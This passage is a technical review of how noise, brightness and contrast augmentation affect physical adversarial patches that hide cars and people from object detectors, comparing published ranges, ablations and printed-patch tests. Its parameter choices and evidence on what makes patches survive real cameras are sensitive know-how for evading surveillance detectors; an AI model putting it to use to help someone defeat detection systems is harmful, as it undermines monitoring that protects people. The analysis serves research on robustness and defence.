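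| Source | Contrast | Brightness | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, printed objects | none listed | × 0.5 to 2.0, and ± 0.15 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0 to 0.1 |
| *patch_transformer.py* | × 0.8 to 1.2 | ± 0.1 | uniform, ± 0.1 |
| *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* | × 0.8 to 1.2 | ± 0.1 | ± 0.1 |
| Guesmi and colleagues, *DAP* | 0.8 to 1.2 | ± 0.1 | ± 0.1 |
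| *CapGen* | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | uniform, 0 to 0.1 |
| Cools and colleagues | × 0.8 to 1.2 | ± 0.1 | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 |
| *The Outline of Deception* | × 0.9 to 1.1 | × 0.8 to 1.2 | none listed |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | none listed | × 0.4 to 1.6 | none listed |

Similar entries in the last column can describe quite different noise. Uniform noise of ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has three times the variance. The noise in *CapGen* is never negative and averages 0.05, so it also brightens the patch if the program simply adds it.

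The agreement among several of these papers is weak evidence that the ranges are right, because researchers have largely reused the numbers along with the code and the method. Kegard, in *adversarial-yolov3-cowc*, describes a repository based on the aerial paper as an adaptation of the one Thys and colleagues released. Cools and colleagues took their framework from *DAP*. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that most patch pipelines resemble that of Thys and colleagues.

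None of these papers describes measuring a camera to choose its ranges. The aerial paper describes its photometric changes as simulating imperfect printing and lighting in the field. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the contrast range to "camera parameters", but Cools and colleagues attribute the same range to lighting. Pavlitska and colleagues took theirs from an earlier paper. The ranges may still be reasonable, but any justification for them came after they were chosen.

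An attacker can measure how printing and photographing change the patch's colours. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on a model that controls robots, printed a board of reference colours, photographed it and trained a small neural network to predict how each colour would come out. It then applied this network to the patch during optimisation. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* describes an older method, D2P, which trains a larger network on hundreds of printed and photographed images. Both methods need a suitable printer and camera, and a colour mapping measured under one lamp may be wrong under another.

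A measured mapping can also include errors that the usual model leaves out. In *patch_transformer.py*, contrast and brightness change red, green and blue equally, so the program never simulates a warm lamp or a printer that makes greens too dark. Only the noise differs between channels, and it averages out over the patch. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* varied the channels separately to allow for printing errors, multiplying each by 0.7 to 1.3 and shifting it by up to 0.15.

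### How much light is a contrast of 0.8 to 1.2?

Photographers measure changes of light in stops, where one stop is a doubling or halving. Converting the ranges to stops takes one assumption, because pixel values aren't proportional to light. Image files store a compressed version, and to a fair approximation

light = pixel^2.2

Multiplying a pixel by 1.2 therefore multiplies the light by 1.2^2.2 = 1.49, or 0.58 stops more. Multiplying it by 0.8 leaves 0.61 of the light, or 0.71 stops less. The whole range spans about 1.3 stops. By a common rule of thumb in photography, open shade is about three stops darker than direct sun, although automatic exposure may compensate for some of that difference.

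The traffic-light attack by Pavlitska and colleagues scales brightness by a factor of 0.4 to 1.6, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* uses 0.5 to 2.0. Both ranges span 4.4 stops, but the first goes 2.9 stops below normal brightness and only 1.5 above, while the second goes 2.2 stops each way.

The added brightness term has no fixed value in stops. Adding 0.1 to a dark pixel of 0.2 corresponds to 1.3 stops more light, but adding it to a bright pixel of 0.8 corresponds to less than 0.4. A brighter lamp would not lift the shadows so much more than the highlights.

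### Why averaging over noise favours some patches

Random noise might look like a mere nuisance to the optimiser, since it is as likely to raise a pixel as to lower it. Its effect on the average loss comes from the shape of the loss around the patch. For small, independent noise with zero mean and variance σ², a second-order expansion gives

average loss ≈ L(p) + ½ × σ² × (sum of the second derivatives of L)

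The slope of the loss drops out because upward and downward changes cancel, and the terms that combine two different pixels drop out because the pixels' noise values are independent. Only the curvature remains, which is how fast the loss rises when a pixel moves either way from its current value. Adding noise is therefore roughly the same as adding a penalty for high curvature.

Suppose two patches have one pixel each. Patch A has a loss of 0.10 and a second derivative of 120, so it works very well, but only at exactly the right pixel value. Patch B has a loss of 0.20 and a second derivative of 12. Uniform noise of ±0.1 has a variance σ² of 0.0033, which raises the average loss to about 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 for patch A and 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 for patch B. Adding noise would therefore change the optimisation's choice from patch A to patch B.

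In a digital test in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), two patches performed almost equally well until noise was added. One could use the full range of brightness and succeeded 89.4% of the time, while the other was restricted to a range of 0.35 and succeeded 89.5% of the time. After random colour changes of up to 20%, meant to imitate printing errors, their success rates fell to 83.3% and 67.2% respectively. A patch restricted to a range of 0.24 fell from 74.2% to 27.3%. These results suggest that strong differences in brightness make a pattern more tolerant of noise, which would fit the conspicuous look of most robust patches. However, the test added noise to finished patches, so it doesn't show what optimising under noise would have produced.

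Brightness and contrast augmentation also penalise curvature, but in only two directions. A brightness change shifts all pixels together, so it penalises curvature only in the direction in which the whole patch gets lighter or darker. A contrast change does the same in the direction that scales the whole pattern. Noise makes smaller changes but covers every direction at once, which for the roof patch in the aerial paper means 96,000 directions (200 × 160 pixels × three colour channels).

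This account of noise is approximate and sometimes poor. Each noise value may be small, but there are 96,000 of them, so the noisy patch is far from the original, and a second-order expansion may not describe the loss there. Older YOLO networks consist largely of piecewise linear functions, whose second derivative is zero except at the kinks, where it doesn't exist. Taking the highest score among many candidates adds more kinks. Averaging over the noise still smooths out the kinks, but the formula doesn't give the amount of smoothing.

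Clipping causes a further problem near black or white, where it cuts off the noise on one side. The noise then no longer has a mean of zero, so the slope of the loss matters again. The formula also implies that noise lowers the average loss, rather than raising it, where the loss curves downwards, as it does near a peak. "Noise penalises curvature" is therefore a more useful guide near a good patch than early in the optimisation.

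### Noise before or after the patch shrinks

A patch usually has more pixels in its file than in the picture that reaches the detector. If it is 200 pixels wide in the file and 40 in the picture, each pixel in the picture corresponds to 5 × 5 = 25 pixels in the file. If the program adds noise before averaging those 25 pixels, most of the noise cancels, and its standard deviation falls by a factor of √25 = 5, from 0.058 to about 0.012.

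In a real camera, the lens blends the details of a distant patch before the light reaches the sensor, and the sensor then adds noise. Distance therefore doesn't reduce this noise, but shrinking the captured frame for the detector does. Reducing a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 averages nine pixels into one, which cuts noise that is independent between pixels to a third.

Noise added to the patch file is a better model of small printing errors, which the lens also averages, than of sensor noise. Unlike sensor noise, it weakens with distance, and it nearly vanishes on a small, distant patch, where the pattern has the fewest pixels. Brightness and contrast changes keep their full strength because they affect all 25 averaged pixels alike.

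Averaging 25 pixels is an idealisation. *patch_transformer.py* adds the noise before it shrinks the patch, but then blends only about four neighbouring pixels and skips the rest. The noise therefore keeps a standard deviation between roughly 0.03 and 0.06, depending on where the sampling points fall. Skipping pixels can also preserve fine detail that a camera would blur away. The program limits this by first running a median filter over the patch, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 7 × 7 block around it.

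Bagley and colleagues design their patch to work even when detail is lost. Their optimisation groups pixels into areas of uniform colour, so blending neighbouring pixels changes little except at the edges.

Other pipelines use a different order. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* rotates and scales the patched picture first, then adds Gaussian noise to all of it and clips the result. Noise added this way is closer to sensor noise. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) pastes the patch, applies its weather augmentation to the whole picture, and then shrinks it to 256 × 256 pixels. Because the order varies, two papers that both report "noise of 0.1" can expose the detector to quite different amounts of noise.

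### The average case and the worst case

EOT minimises the average loss, and a good average can hide a bad case. The alternative is to minimise the loss under the most unfavourable transformation in the range:

largest L(x with t(p) pasted in) over all allowed t

The program then alternates between finding the brightness and contrast at which the current patch works worst and improving the patch under those settings. Bagley and colleagues note that some patch pipelines use this kind of adversarial optimisation instead of random sampling.

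Consider two imaginary patches, with the objectness score that a person receives in three kinds of light:

| | Dim | Normal | Bright | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Patch B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Minimising the average selects patch A, while minimising the worst case selects patch B. With a detection threshold of 0.4, patch B hides the person in all three kinds of light and patch A in only two. With a threshold of 0.3, patch B never works, while patch A still works in two. An attacker who must never be seen would want the worst-case method, but optimising for one difficult condition can leave the patch too weak to work in ordinary ones.

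Random sampling has the opposite weakness, because it rarely tests extreme combinations of contrast and brightness. When the program draws the two independently, both fall in the top tenth of their ranges in only about 1 of 100 draws. A patch can fail on those draws without changing the average much.

Considering the worst case makes sense for a few settings that change the whole patch, but much less for noise on individual pixels. If all 96,000 values of the aerial patch affect the loss equally, then to a first approximation the worst possible noise within ±0.1 changes the loss about 540 times as much as typical random noise. No camera would produce such noise by chance, because it would amount to a second adversarial pattern optimised to undo the first.

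### What a range that is too wide costs

One pattern has to work under every condition in the range, so each added condition rules out some patterns that would have worked under the others. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. If the range is too wide, no change is large enough. For example, a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value would erase the attack.

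Wide ranges also waste some random draws. At a factor of 1.6, every pixel above 0.625 clips to full brightness, so the lighter part of the pattern becomes uniform and receives no gradient. At a factor of 0.4, nothing clips, but the factor compresses the whole pattern into the range 0 to 0.4 and multiplies the gradient by 0.4.

Darkening the whole picture also wastes draws. Woo and Lee multiply its lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1. When the factor is near 0, the picture is almost black, and a detector is likely to miss the car whatever the patch looks like. The loss is then already low and gives the optimiser little information about the pattern. Their weather effects together reduced the detector's mAP on pictures without a patch from 56% to 34%, so such cases are probably common.

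*Physical Adversarial Textures that Fool Visual Object Tracking* (2019), which attacks programs that follow an object through a video, found that a wider range of lighting made the optimisation converge much more slowly. Narrowing the range had little effect on the attack's strength. These tests took place in simulation, so they don't establish how much variation a real scene would require.

Augmentation can also weaken the patch. Guesmi and colleagues tested natural-looking patches produced by a generative network. Without transformations, the patches reduced a detector's mAP to 23.4%. When the optimisation included noise, rotation and simulated creases, mAP fell only to 29.8%. Allowing less natural patches lowered mAP to 13.2% without transformations and 21.5% with them, a similar gap. The test doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of rotation and creases, and a generative network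 can produce fewer patterns than an optimiser that sets every pixel freely. A digitally weaker patch may also be worth accepting if it survives printing better, but these figures don't show whether it does.

Too narrow a range also makes the patch less effective. In *AdvScene* (2026), patches optimised without EOT worked from almost no camera position. Stronger EOT enlarged the area in which they worked, but the gains shrank beyond a certain strength. This result mainly concerns geometric changes, so it doesn't quantify the effect of brightness or contrast.

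## Which augmentations help when they are compared?

An ablation tests an augmentation directly by comparing two patches that differ only in whether the optimiser used it. A complete ablation of noise, brightness and contrast would take eight patches, one for each combination of the three, and would be most convincing if all eight were printed and filmed in the same light. The published comparisons fall well short of this. The most thorough ones test weather augmentation, added to the usual photometric and geometric changes.

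### Adding weather to the usual changes

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* describes an attack on a YOLOv3 model retrained to find cars in overhead pictures. The researchers photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They tried one design that went on the roof of a car and another made of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground along three sides of the car so that a driver could park inside the pattern.

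Every optimised patch went through the usual random changes of noise, brightness, contrast, size and rotation. For some patches, the program also altered the whole picture after pasting in the patch, by changing the sun's brightness or adding snow, rain, fog or autumn leaves. If weather augmentation helps, these patches should work better than the others, at least in bad weather.

To compare them, the researchers defined an average objectness reduction rate. For each car it is

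(score without the patch − score with the patch) / score without the patch

and the final figure is the average over the cars that the detector found in the unaltered test pictures. A car whose objectness falls from 0.90 to 0.36 contributes 0.6. The program looks for the highest-scoring box that still overlaps the original one, with a threshold close to zero, so even a car that the detector would no longer report gets a score.

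| Scene and placement | Patch | Ordinary test pictures | Weather-altered test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof | Optimised without weather | 0.712 | 0.615 |
| Street, roof | Optimised with weather | 0.602 | 0.558 |
| Street, roof | Random pattern | 0.290 | 0.303 |
| Street, around the car | Optimised without weather | 0.814 | 0.706 |
| Street, around the car | Random pattern | 0.220 | 0.291 |
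| Car park, roof | Optimised without weather | 0.878 | 0.768 |
| Car park, roof | Optimised with weather | 0.856 | 0.693 |
| Car park, roof | Random pattern | 0.513 | 0.294 |

Weather augmentation made the roof patches weaker in both places, even on pictures with simulated weather. The detector's average precision led to the same conclusion. The researchers therefore didn't use weather augmentation for the strips at all. (They made no strips for the car park, where the cars stood too close together.)

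A patch can have a large effect just by covering part of the car. In the car park, a random pattern on the roof removed about half of the objectness. The average reduction in objectness also doesn't measure how many cars the detector missed. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses a car that scored 0.9 once the score falls by about 44%. If a patch removed the whole score from half of such cars and 42% from the others, the average reduction would be 0.71, but the detector would still find half of them.

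### Testing a patch under its own training conditions

In these digital tests, as in those by Thys and colleagues, the program applied the same kinds of random change to the finished patches that it had used to optimise them, so the tests are circular and give little evidence of how the patches would perform with real cameras.

Circularity also distorts comparisons between augmentations. Suppose a researcher optimises one patch with random noise and one without, then tests both with the same kind of noise. The first patch should do better, because the test measures almost exactly what the optimiser was minimising. The second patch should do better in a test without noise, for the same reason. Neither result shows which patch would work better after printing, because that depends on how closely the noise resembles the errors of a printer and a camera.

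The weather result is informative because it went against this expectation. On the weather-altered pictures, the patches optimised with weather did worse than those optimised without it, despite the familiar conditions. If the loss had matched the measure and the test pictures had resembled the training pictures closely enough, a perfect optimiser would have done at least as well with weather, because it could have chosen the patch optimised without it.

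Therefore, either the optimisation itself went wrong, or lowering the loss did not reliably improve the measured result. Both are plausible. Woo and Lee, who later repeated the comparison, suggest that fog, rain and strong brightness changes pull the gradient in different directions from one step to the next, and that haze and blur partly mask the patch. The loss also differed from the measure, because it used only the highest objectness score in each picture, while the measure averaged over all the cars.

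The experiment does not compare patches optimised with and without noise, brightness and contrast augmentation. Every optimised patch was optimised with all three, and the random patterns were not optimised. The gap between 0.712 and 0.290 therefore shows the value of optimising a patch, but none of it can be attributed to photometric augmentation in particular.

### The same comparison with a second measure

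Woo and Lee repeated the digital test in June 2026 with the same street scene, the same type of detector and a third placement, in which two strips lie on either side of the car. For each picture, their program chose with equal probability between brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change. Brightening and darkening alter only the brightness, but by much more than the usual ±0.1, up to a doubling of the lightness. The comparison therefore partly tests extreme brightness augmentation, mixed with four other effects.

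The results include both the fall in objectness and the detector's mAP. A stronger attack produces a higher figure in the objectness columns and a lower one in the mAP columns.

| Placement | Weather in optimisation | Fall in objectness, ordinary pictures | Fall in objectness, weather pictures | mAP, ordinary pictures | mAP, weather pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | No | 72.59% | 64.09% | 5.98% | 7.07% |
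| Roof | Yes | 53.76% | 54.44% | 4.10% | 6.38% |
| Around the car | No | 85.51% | 78.02% | 7.46% | 9.52% |
| Around the car | Yes | 79.37% | 71.80% | 4.93% | 6.57% |
| Both sides | No | 67.43% | 62.43% | 10.85% | 13.50% |
| Both sides | Yes | 66.46% | 59.36% | 5.54% | 12.28% |

In all six pairs, the patch made without weather augmentation does better on the fall in objectness, and the patch made with it does better on mAP. Woo and Lee treat objectness as their main measure and conclude that weather augmentation doesn't help. They describe the mAP results as consistent with the objectness results, which is true for optimised versus random patches but not for the effect of weather augmentation.

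The two measures can disagree because the objectness measure averages how far the scores fall, while a car is detected only if its score stays above a threshold. For example, two cars might both score 0.9 without a patch. Patch A lowers one to 0.01 and the other to 0.60, an average fall of 66%. Patch B lowers both to 0.40, an average fall of 56%. With a threshold of 0.5, patch A hides one car and patch B hides both. False boxes could also explain part of the disagreement, since they lower mAP without affecting the objectness of the real cars. The share of cars that the detector missed would help explain the disagreement, but neither paper gives it for the digital tests.

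Some of the differences are also too small to trust. Where the two studies used the same recipe in the same street, their results for optimised patches differ by 1 to 7 percentage points. Weather augmentation changes the results for the strips by no more than that, 1 to 6 points. Only the roof patch shows a clearly larger gap in objectness, of 10 points on the weather pictures and 19 on the ordinary ones. The gaps in mAP are 0.7 to 5.3 points, compared with an mAP of 56% on ordinary pictures without a patch. It is therefore unclear whether weather augmentation helps to hide cars, and if it does, the digital benefit is probably modest.

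Another setting in the same experiments mattered far more. Woo and Lee varied the weight of the total variation term, which rewards smoothness, for the patch around the car:

| Weight of the smoothness term | Fall in objectness, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.18% |
| 1 | 80.79% |
| 2.5 | 79.37% |
| 5.5 | 72.54% |
| 20 | 53.52% |
| 40 | 47.19% |

Raising the weight of the smoothness term from 0 to 1 more than doubled the patch's effect, even in a test without a printer or a camera. This is probably because the program shrinks the patch before pasting it, which destroys the fine detail that an optimiser produces without the smoothness term. At a weight of 40, the patch was almost a single colour.

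The smoothness weight also makes the effect of weather augmentation harder to judge. Woo and Lee used a weight of 2.5 both with and without weather, as did the earlier paper. The best weight may differ between the two, and if it does, part of the apparent effect of weather would come from using a weight that suited one kind of patch better.

### What happened to the printed patches

After digital tests, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* printed only patches optimised without weather augmentation. This left out the most relevant test of weather augmentation, which is supposed to help in real outdoor light. The printed results do show how well the digital results predicted the patches' effect on real cars.

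The researchers put patches on or around three cars, filmed them from above, and divided the average objectness score in frames with a patch by the average in frames without one. A ratio of 0.25 means the average score was three quarters lower with a patch.

| Scene | Car | Placement | Light | Movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.251 |
| Street | Grey | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.255 |
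| Street | Grey | Roof | Both | Moving | 0.343 |
| Street | Grey | Around the car | Sun | Parked | 0.429 |
| Street | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.285 |
| Street | White | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.197 |
| Street | White | Roof | Both | Moving | 0.286 |
| Street | White | Around the car | Sun | Parked | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.509 |
| Car park | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.746 |
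| Car park | Blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.208 |

Only two pairs of results compare sun and shade for the same parked car in the same place. The grey car's ratio hardly changed, and the patch on the white car worked somewhat better in the shade. The strongest result in the car park was also in the shade, but it came from the blue car, which has no result in the sun and scored lower than the others even without a patch. Results differed more between the street and the car park. The ratio for the white car in the sun was 0.285 in the street and 0.746 in the car park, but the camera, its height and the patch were also different.

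The better placement changed between the digital and the physical tests. Digitally, the strips around the car removed 81% of the objectness in the street and the roof patch 71%. On the printed patches in the sun, the roof patch removed 75% from the grey car and 72% from the white one, very close to the digital figure, whereas the strips removed only 57% and 25%. (The digital and physical measures average the scores slightly differently, so small differences between them mean little.)

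Woo and Lee offer a plausible explanation. The strips are always in the right position relative to the car on a computer, but on a real street a small placement error, a change of viewpoint or an obstruction alters that relation. A patch on the roof, by contrast, moves with the car. The optimisation varied the size and rotation of the patch, and its photometric changes could not make the patch robust to a misplaced strip.

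The table also lacks results for printed random patterns. In the digital test for the car park, a random pattern on the roof reduced objectness by 51%. The printed, optimised patches on the two sunlit cars there reduced it by 49% and 25%. Those two reductions could come largely from covering the roof, though the 79% reduction for the blue car is harder to explain that way.

Woo and Lee's paper also contains a table of results for printed patches, but these come from the earlier experiment. They credit the table to the earlier paper, and its totals of 5,225 frames for the street and 2,126 for the car park match that paper's exactly.

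### A failure without augmentation

Patches did much worse in a separate physical test filmed from above. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used Lee and Kolter's method against four versions of Faster R-CNN. They optimised one patch with random resizing and the others without any of the method's usual random transformations. They printed the patches about 1.2 metres wide, fixed them to the roof of a Jeep or laid them beside its route in the Californian desert, and filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up.

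The digital attack had worked well. For the version of the detector trained on aerial pictures of cars, a small patch lowered mAP from 0.45 to 0.19 and a large one lowered it to zero, while random patterns of the same sizes lowered it to 0.40 and 0.27. But in the drone footage, Hartnett and colleagues could not find any frame in which a patch worked as intended.

Comparing this result with the roof patches in the street can't show that augmentation made the difference, because the two experiments also differ in the detector, the loss, the height of the camera and the quality of the target models. Hartnett and colleagues mainly suspect scale. At 30 cm per pixel, their patch for satellite pictures represented a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the print. In one digital example, shrinking the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. Yet the patch optimised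 with random resizing did no better, so the obvious geometric augmentation did not solve the problem either.

When the researchers photographed the printed patches from close up with a phone, the detector reported many false objects on them, as it had in the digital tests. These patches were made without random noise, brightness or contrast augmentation, so some of their effect seems to have survived printing and photographing without it. However, the control was a photograph of a white wall. A print of random colours would have been a better control, because any busy pattern might produce false detections in a detector trained on satellite pictures.

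### Noise, brightness and contrast by themselves

The supplement to the T-shirt paper by Guesmi and colleagues comes closest to a digital ablation of photometric augmentation. In the main paper, adding noise, rotation and simulated creases together had weakened patches from a generative network. The supplement adds the changes in stages, starting with noise, brightness and contrast together, with YOLOv3 as the target. The three columns of results correspond to different limits on the generative network's input. A lower limit gives a more natural-looking patch, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

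| Changes during optimisation | Limit 1 | Limit 50 | Limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.81% | 47.57% | 49.67% |
| Noise, brightness and contrast | 52.55% | 48.51% | 49.60% |
| The same, with rotation | 54.05% | 50.44% | 49.99% |
| The same, with rotation and creases | 55.16% | 52.07% | 51.76% |

Adding all three photometric changes moved mAP by less than one point, down in two columns and up in the third. Rotation and creases each changed mAP more in most cases, but even these differences are close to the variation between runs. A limit of 100 allows every patch that a limit of 50 allows, so its attack should be at least as strong. Yet with no augmentation, its mAP was two points higher, which means a weaker attack.

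The figures come from the optimisation runs, so each patch was probably measured under the conditions used to make it. If so, they show that an optimiser can accommodate the usual photometric ranges with almost no loss of patch performance. They do not show whether the augmentation helps, because a patch optimised without it might have tolerated the same changes.

*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* supports the second possibility, at least for classifiers. Its targets are ResNet50 networks, so the results may not carry over to detectors. The test of photometric changes is fair because the optimisation varied only the patch's position, rotation and size.

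Random colour changes of up to 20% lowered the success rate of the patch with the full range of brightness by only about six percentage points, and adding a constant to all its pixels did not lower it at all, so photometric augmentation had little loss to recover. A slight blur over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels lowered the rate far more, from 89.4% to 47.8%.

The usual photometric formula does not include blur. The patch was also optimised without a smoothness term, so it probably kept much of the fine texture that blur destroys. Together with the effect of smoothness in Woo and Lee's experiments, this suggests that losing detail harms a patch more than moderate noise or a uniform change in brightness does.

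Patches with a restricted range of brightness tolerated random colour changes far less well, so noise augmentation may be more valuable for inconspicuous patches. The constant shift was a mild test because it was too small to clip any pixels.

Other designs include photometric augmentation without testing it separately. *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023) presents a patch against detectors on drones, with the usual ranges for noise, brightness and contrast. It also models printing by multiplying the red, green and blue channels by random factors centred on 0.5, which makes the colours much duller before the other changes are applied. This departs considerably from the standard recipe, and an ablation could have shown whether it helped.

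Shrestha and colleagues chose the ranges by trial but report no results for the alternatives. All their tests were digital. Enlarging the patch from 20% to 30% of the car's bounding box raised the attack success rate from 41% to 78%. Like the effect of smoothness, this is far larger than any effect researchers have measured for photometric augmentation.

Only one of these groups set out to compare individual transformations in front of a real camera. In *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Sava, Schulze and colleagues (2022) tested attacks at several distances and angles. Some transformations were essential whatever the target class, but not sufficient on their own. The usefulness of the others depended on the situation, with some helping at long range but not close up. An earlier thesis on the same question, Sava's *Robust Physical Attacks on Neural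 Networks* (2021), targeted a modern object detector. It also found that some transformations were essential, while others determined the position from which the attack worked best.

These findings give good reason to doubt that any fixed list of augmentations is best for every attack. But the summaries of both works don't name the transformations, so the findings can't count as evidence for noise, brightness or contrast. None of the other groups printed two otherwise identical patches, one made with the usual photometric changes and one without.

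### Erasing parts of the patch

The usual photometric changes never remove a whole region of the patch. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *DePatch* that this leaves a weakness they call self-coupling. The optimiser adjusts all parts of the patch at once, so each part may come to depend on the others, and damage to a small area can disable the whole pattern.

Their remedy is a different kind of augmentation. At each step, the program divides the patch into a grid of blocks and makes some of them transparent at random, so the person's clothing shows through. It also shifts the grid by a random distance each time, which stops the optimiser from adapting to fixed borders. The grid starts at 2 by 2 blocks and becomes finer in stages, up to 6 by 6. Within each stage, the share of transparent blocks rises from 20% to 50%. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss only by making the remaining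 parts work without the missing ones.

Cheng and colleagues kept the usual noise, brightness, contrast and rotation, and compared their patch, DePatch, with the one by Thys and colleagues on the INRIA photographs. Without any changes in the test, YOLOv2's average precision was almost the same with DePatch (17.75%) as with the older patch (18.55%). When the test included the usual random changes, average precision rose to 20.06% with DePatch and 32.87% with the older patch.

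The older patch lost a good part of its effect under the changes applied in the test, even though it had been optimised under the same ones. Optimising a patch under a transformation evidently doesn't make it immune to that transformation. DePatch tolerated the changes much better, although random erasing, its new component, imitates neither noise nor lighting. Because the changes included rotation, it is unknown how much of this gain came from better tolerance of photometric changes.

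DePatch also has a new loss, which accounts for how well each box fits the person. With the old loss, block erasing gave an average precision of 24.76% under the usual changes, which kept roughly two thirds of the improvement over the older patch. Other ways of erasing were less reliable. Cutout, which removes a single square, gave 39.31%, and GridMask, which removes a regular pattern of squares, gave 37.88%, both worse than no erasing. Random Erasing, which varies the position, shape and size of the gap, gave 24.32%.

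DePatch's lead was even larger when part of the patch was covered in the test, but that comparison favours DePatch because it was optimised with pieces missing and the older patch was not.

Cheng and colleagues then printed both patches as posters and filmed three people wearing them, taking 108 frames for each condition. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Condition | Patch by Thys and colleagues | DePatch |
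|---|---|---|
| 1.5 metres | 12% | 70% |
| 3 metres | 59% | 90% |
| 4.5 metres | 0% | 83% |
| One hand over the patch | 2% | 96% |
| Both hands over the patch | 0% | 81% |
| Outdoors | 25% | 57% |

This is the strongest evidence from printed patches in these studies that changing the optimisation can make a patch more robust. It also shows that the usual augmentation does not guarantee robustness, since the older patch was optimised with all of it and still failed completely at 4.5 metres.

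The success rates overstate how often DePatch hid a person. A frame counted as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.5 or if its box overlapped the person too little, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their patch sometimes causes misplaced "person" boxes. A surveillance system would still register someone in those frames. The researchers also printed only the finished design, not the version with the old loss, so the poster test can't separate the effect of erasing from that of the new loss.

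## Does editing pixels reproduce a change of light?

Photometric augmentation can prepare a patch for a real camera only if the edited images resemble what the camera records when the light changes. Augmentation edits the finished pixel values, whereas a lamp changes the light entering the lens, before the camera adjusts to it and processes the image. Small changes in ordinary light can look much the same either way, but the results differ greatly when pixel values clip, the scene is dark or the light is coloured.

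### What a lamp changes

Raw sensor readings are roughly proportional to light, up to the sensor's limit, and the ISP then compresses them with a tone curve. If this curve followed light = pixel^2.2 and nothing clipped, doubling the light would multiply every finished pixel by 1.37, so the usual contrast factor could reproduce the change exactly. Real tone curves are more complicated. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, argue that ordinary changes of contrast, brightness and hue therefore produce pictures that no camera could take under any ambient light.

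Clipping causes a larger error. Suppose two neighbouring colours in a patch fill the sensor to 30% and 60% of its limit, which gives finished values of about 0.58 and 0.79. If the light becomes four times stronger and the exposure stays the same, both colours exceed the limit and become 1, so the pattern disappears. The strongest combination of the usual changes, a contrast of 1.2 and a brightness of +0.1, turns the original values into 0.79 and 1, which keeps nearly all of the difference between them.

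Most cameras also adjust their exposure. In brighter light they shorten the exposure time or lower the gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal), so the picture may hardly change. In dim light they lengthen the exposure, which blurs anything that moves, or raise the gain, which amplifies noise as well. The ISP also estimates the colour of the light and rescales red, green and blue to compensate. A warm lamp can therefore leave a strong tint in one scene and almost none in another, depending on what else is in view.

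Coloured light also affects each ink differently. For each colour channel, the sensor adds up

light × reflectance of the ink × sensitivity of the channel

over all wavelengths. Under a pure red lamp, white paper and red ink look almost the same, while green and blue ink look nearly black. A hue slider instead rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. A rotation of 120 degrees turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red, which no lamp can do.

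Multiplying the three channels by different factors comes closer to reproducing a change of light. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) does this to raw sensor data when training ordinary vision models. But two inks can have the same red, green and blue values under one lamp but different values under another, and no calculation on three channels can predict that. *SwitchPatch* (2025) exploits this interaction between ink and light. One printed patch makes a depth-estimation model place a vehicle too far away under red light and too close under green. The attack succeeds more often at night than in the early afternoon, when sunlight weakens the effect of the coloured lamp.

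### Sensor noise

Light arrives as separate photons, so the number that reaches a pixel varies randomly even when the lamp is steady. The variance of this number equals its average. The sensor's electronics add more noise, both before and after amplification. Yoshimura and colleagues use a standard model that combines these sources:

variance of a raw reading = g × α × μ + g² × σ_d² + σ_r²

μ is the expected reading, g is the gain, and α converts photons into signal. σ_d² and σ_r² are the variances of the noise added before and after amplification. The photon term, g × α × μ, grows with the pixel's brightness. To check the model, they photographed a colour chart in bursts of 100 frames at three gain settings. At each setting, the variance rose almost linearly with brightness, as the formula predicts.

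Patch optimisation normally uses the same noise range for bright and dark pixels. This is less wrong than the formula suggests, because the tone curve compresses bright tones more than dark ones. For an imaginary camera whose pixels collect 10,000 photons at the sensor's limit, ignoring electronic noise, the standard deviation in the raw data is 0.0071 for a pixel at half the limit and 0.0022 for one at 5%. In the finished picture, under the 2.2 rule, these become 0.0047 and 0.0052.

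The more serious error is that fixed noise doesn't change with the amount of light. If the light becomes 16 times weaker and the camera raises its gain to compensate, the noise in both pixels becomes four times stronger. The usual uniform noise of ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058 at every light level. Photon noise would reach that level only if a pixel collected about 60 photons at the sensor's limit, which means a very dark scene. In daylight, the usual noise is much stronger than the noise the sensor adds.

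Blurring a finished picture has a similar problem, because it smooths out the noise from the camera's electronics, which shaking a real camera does not do.

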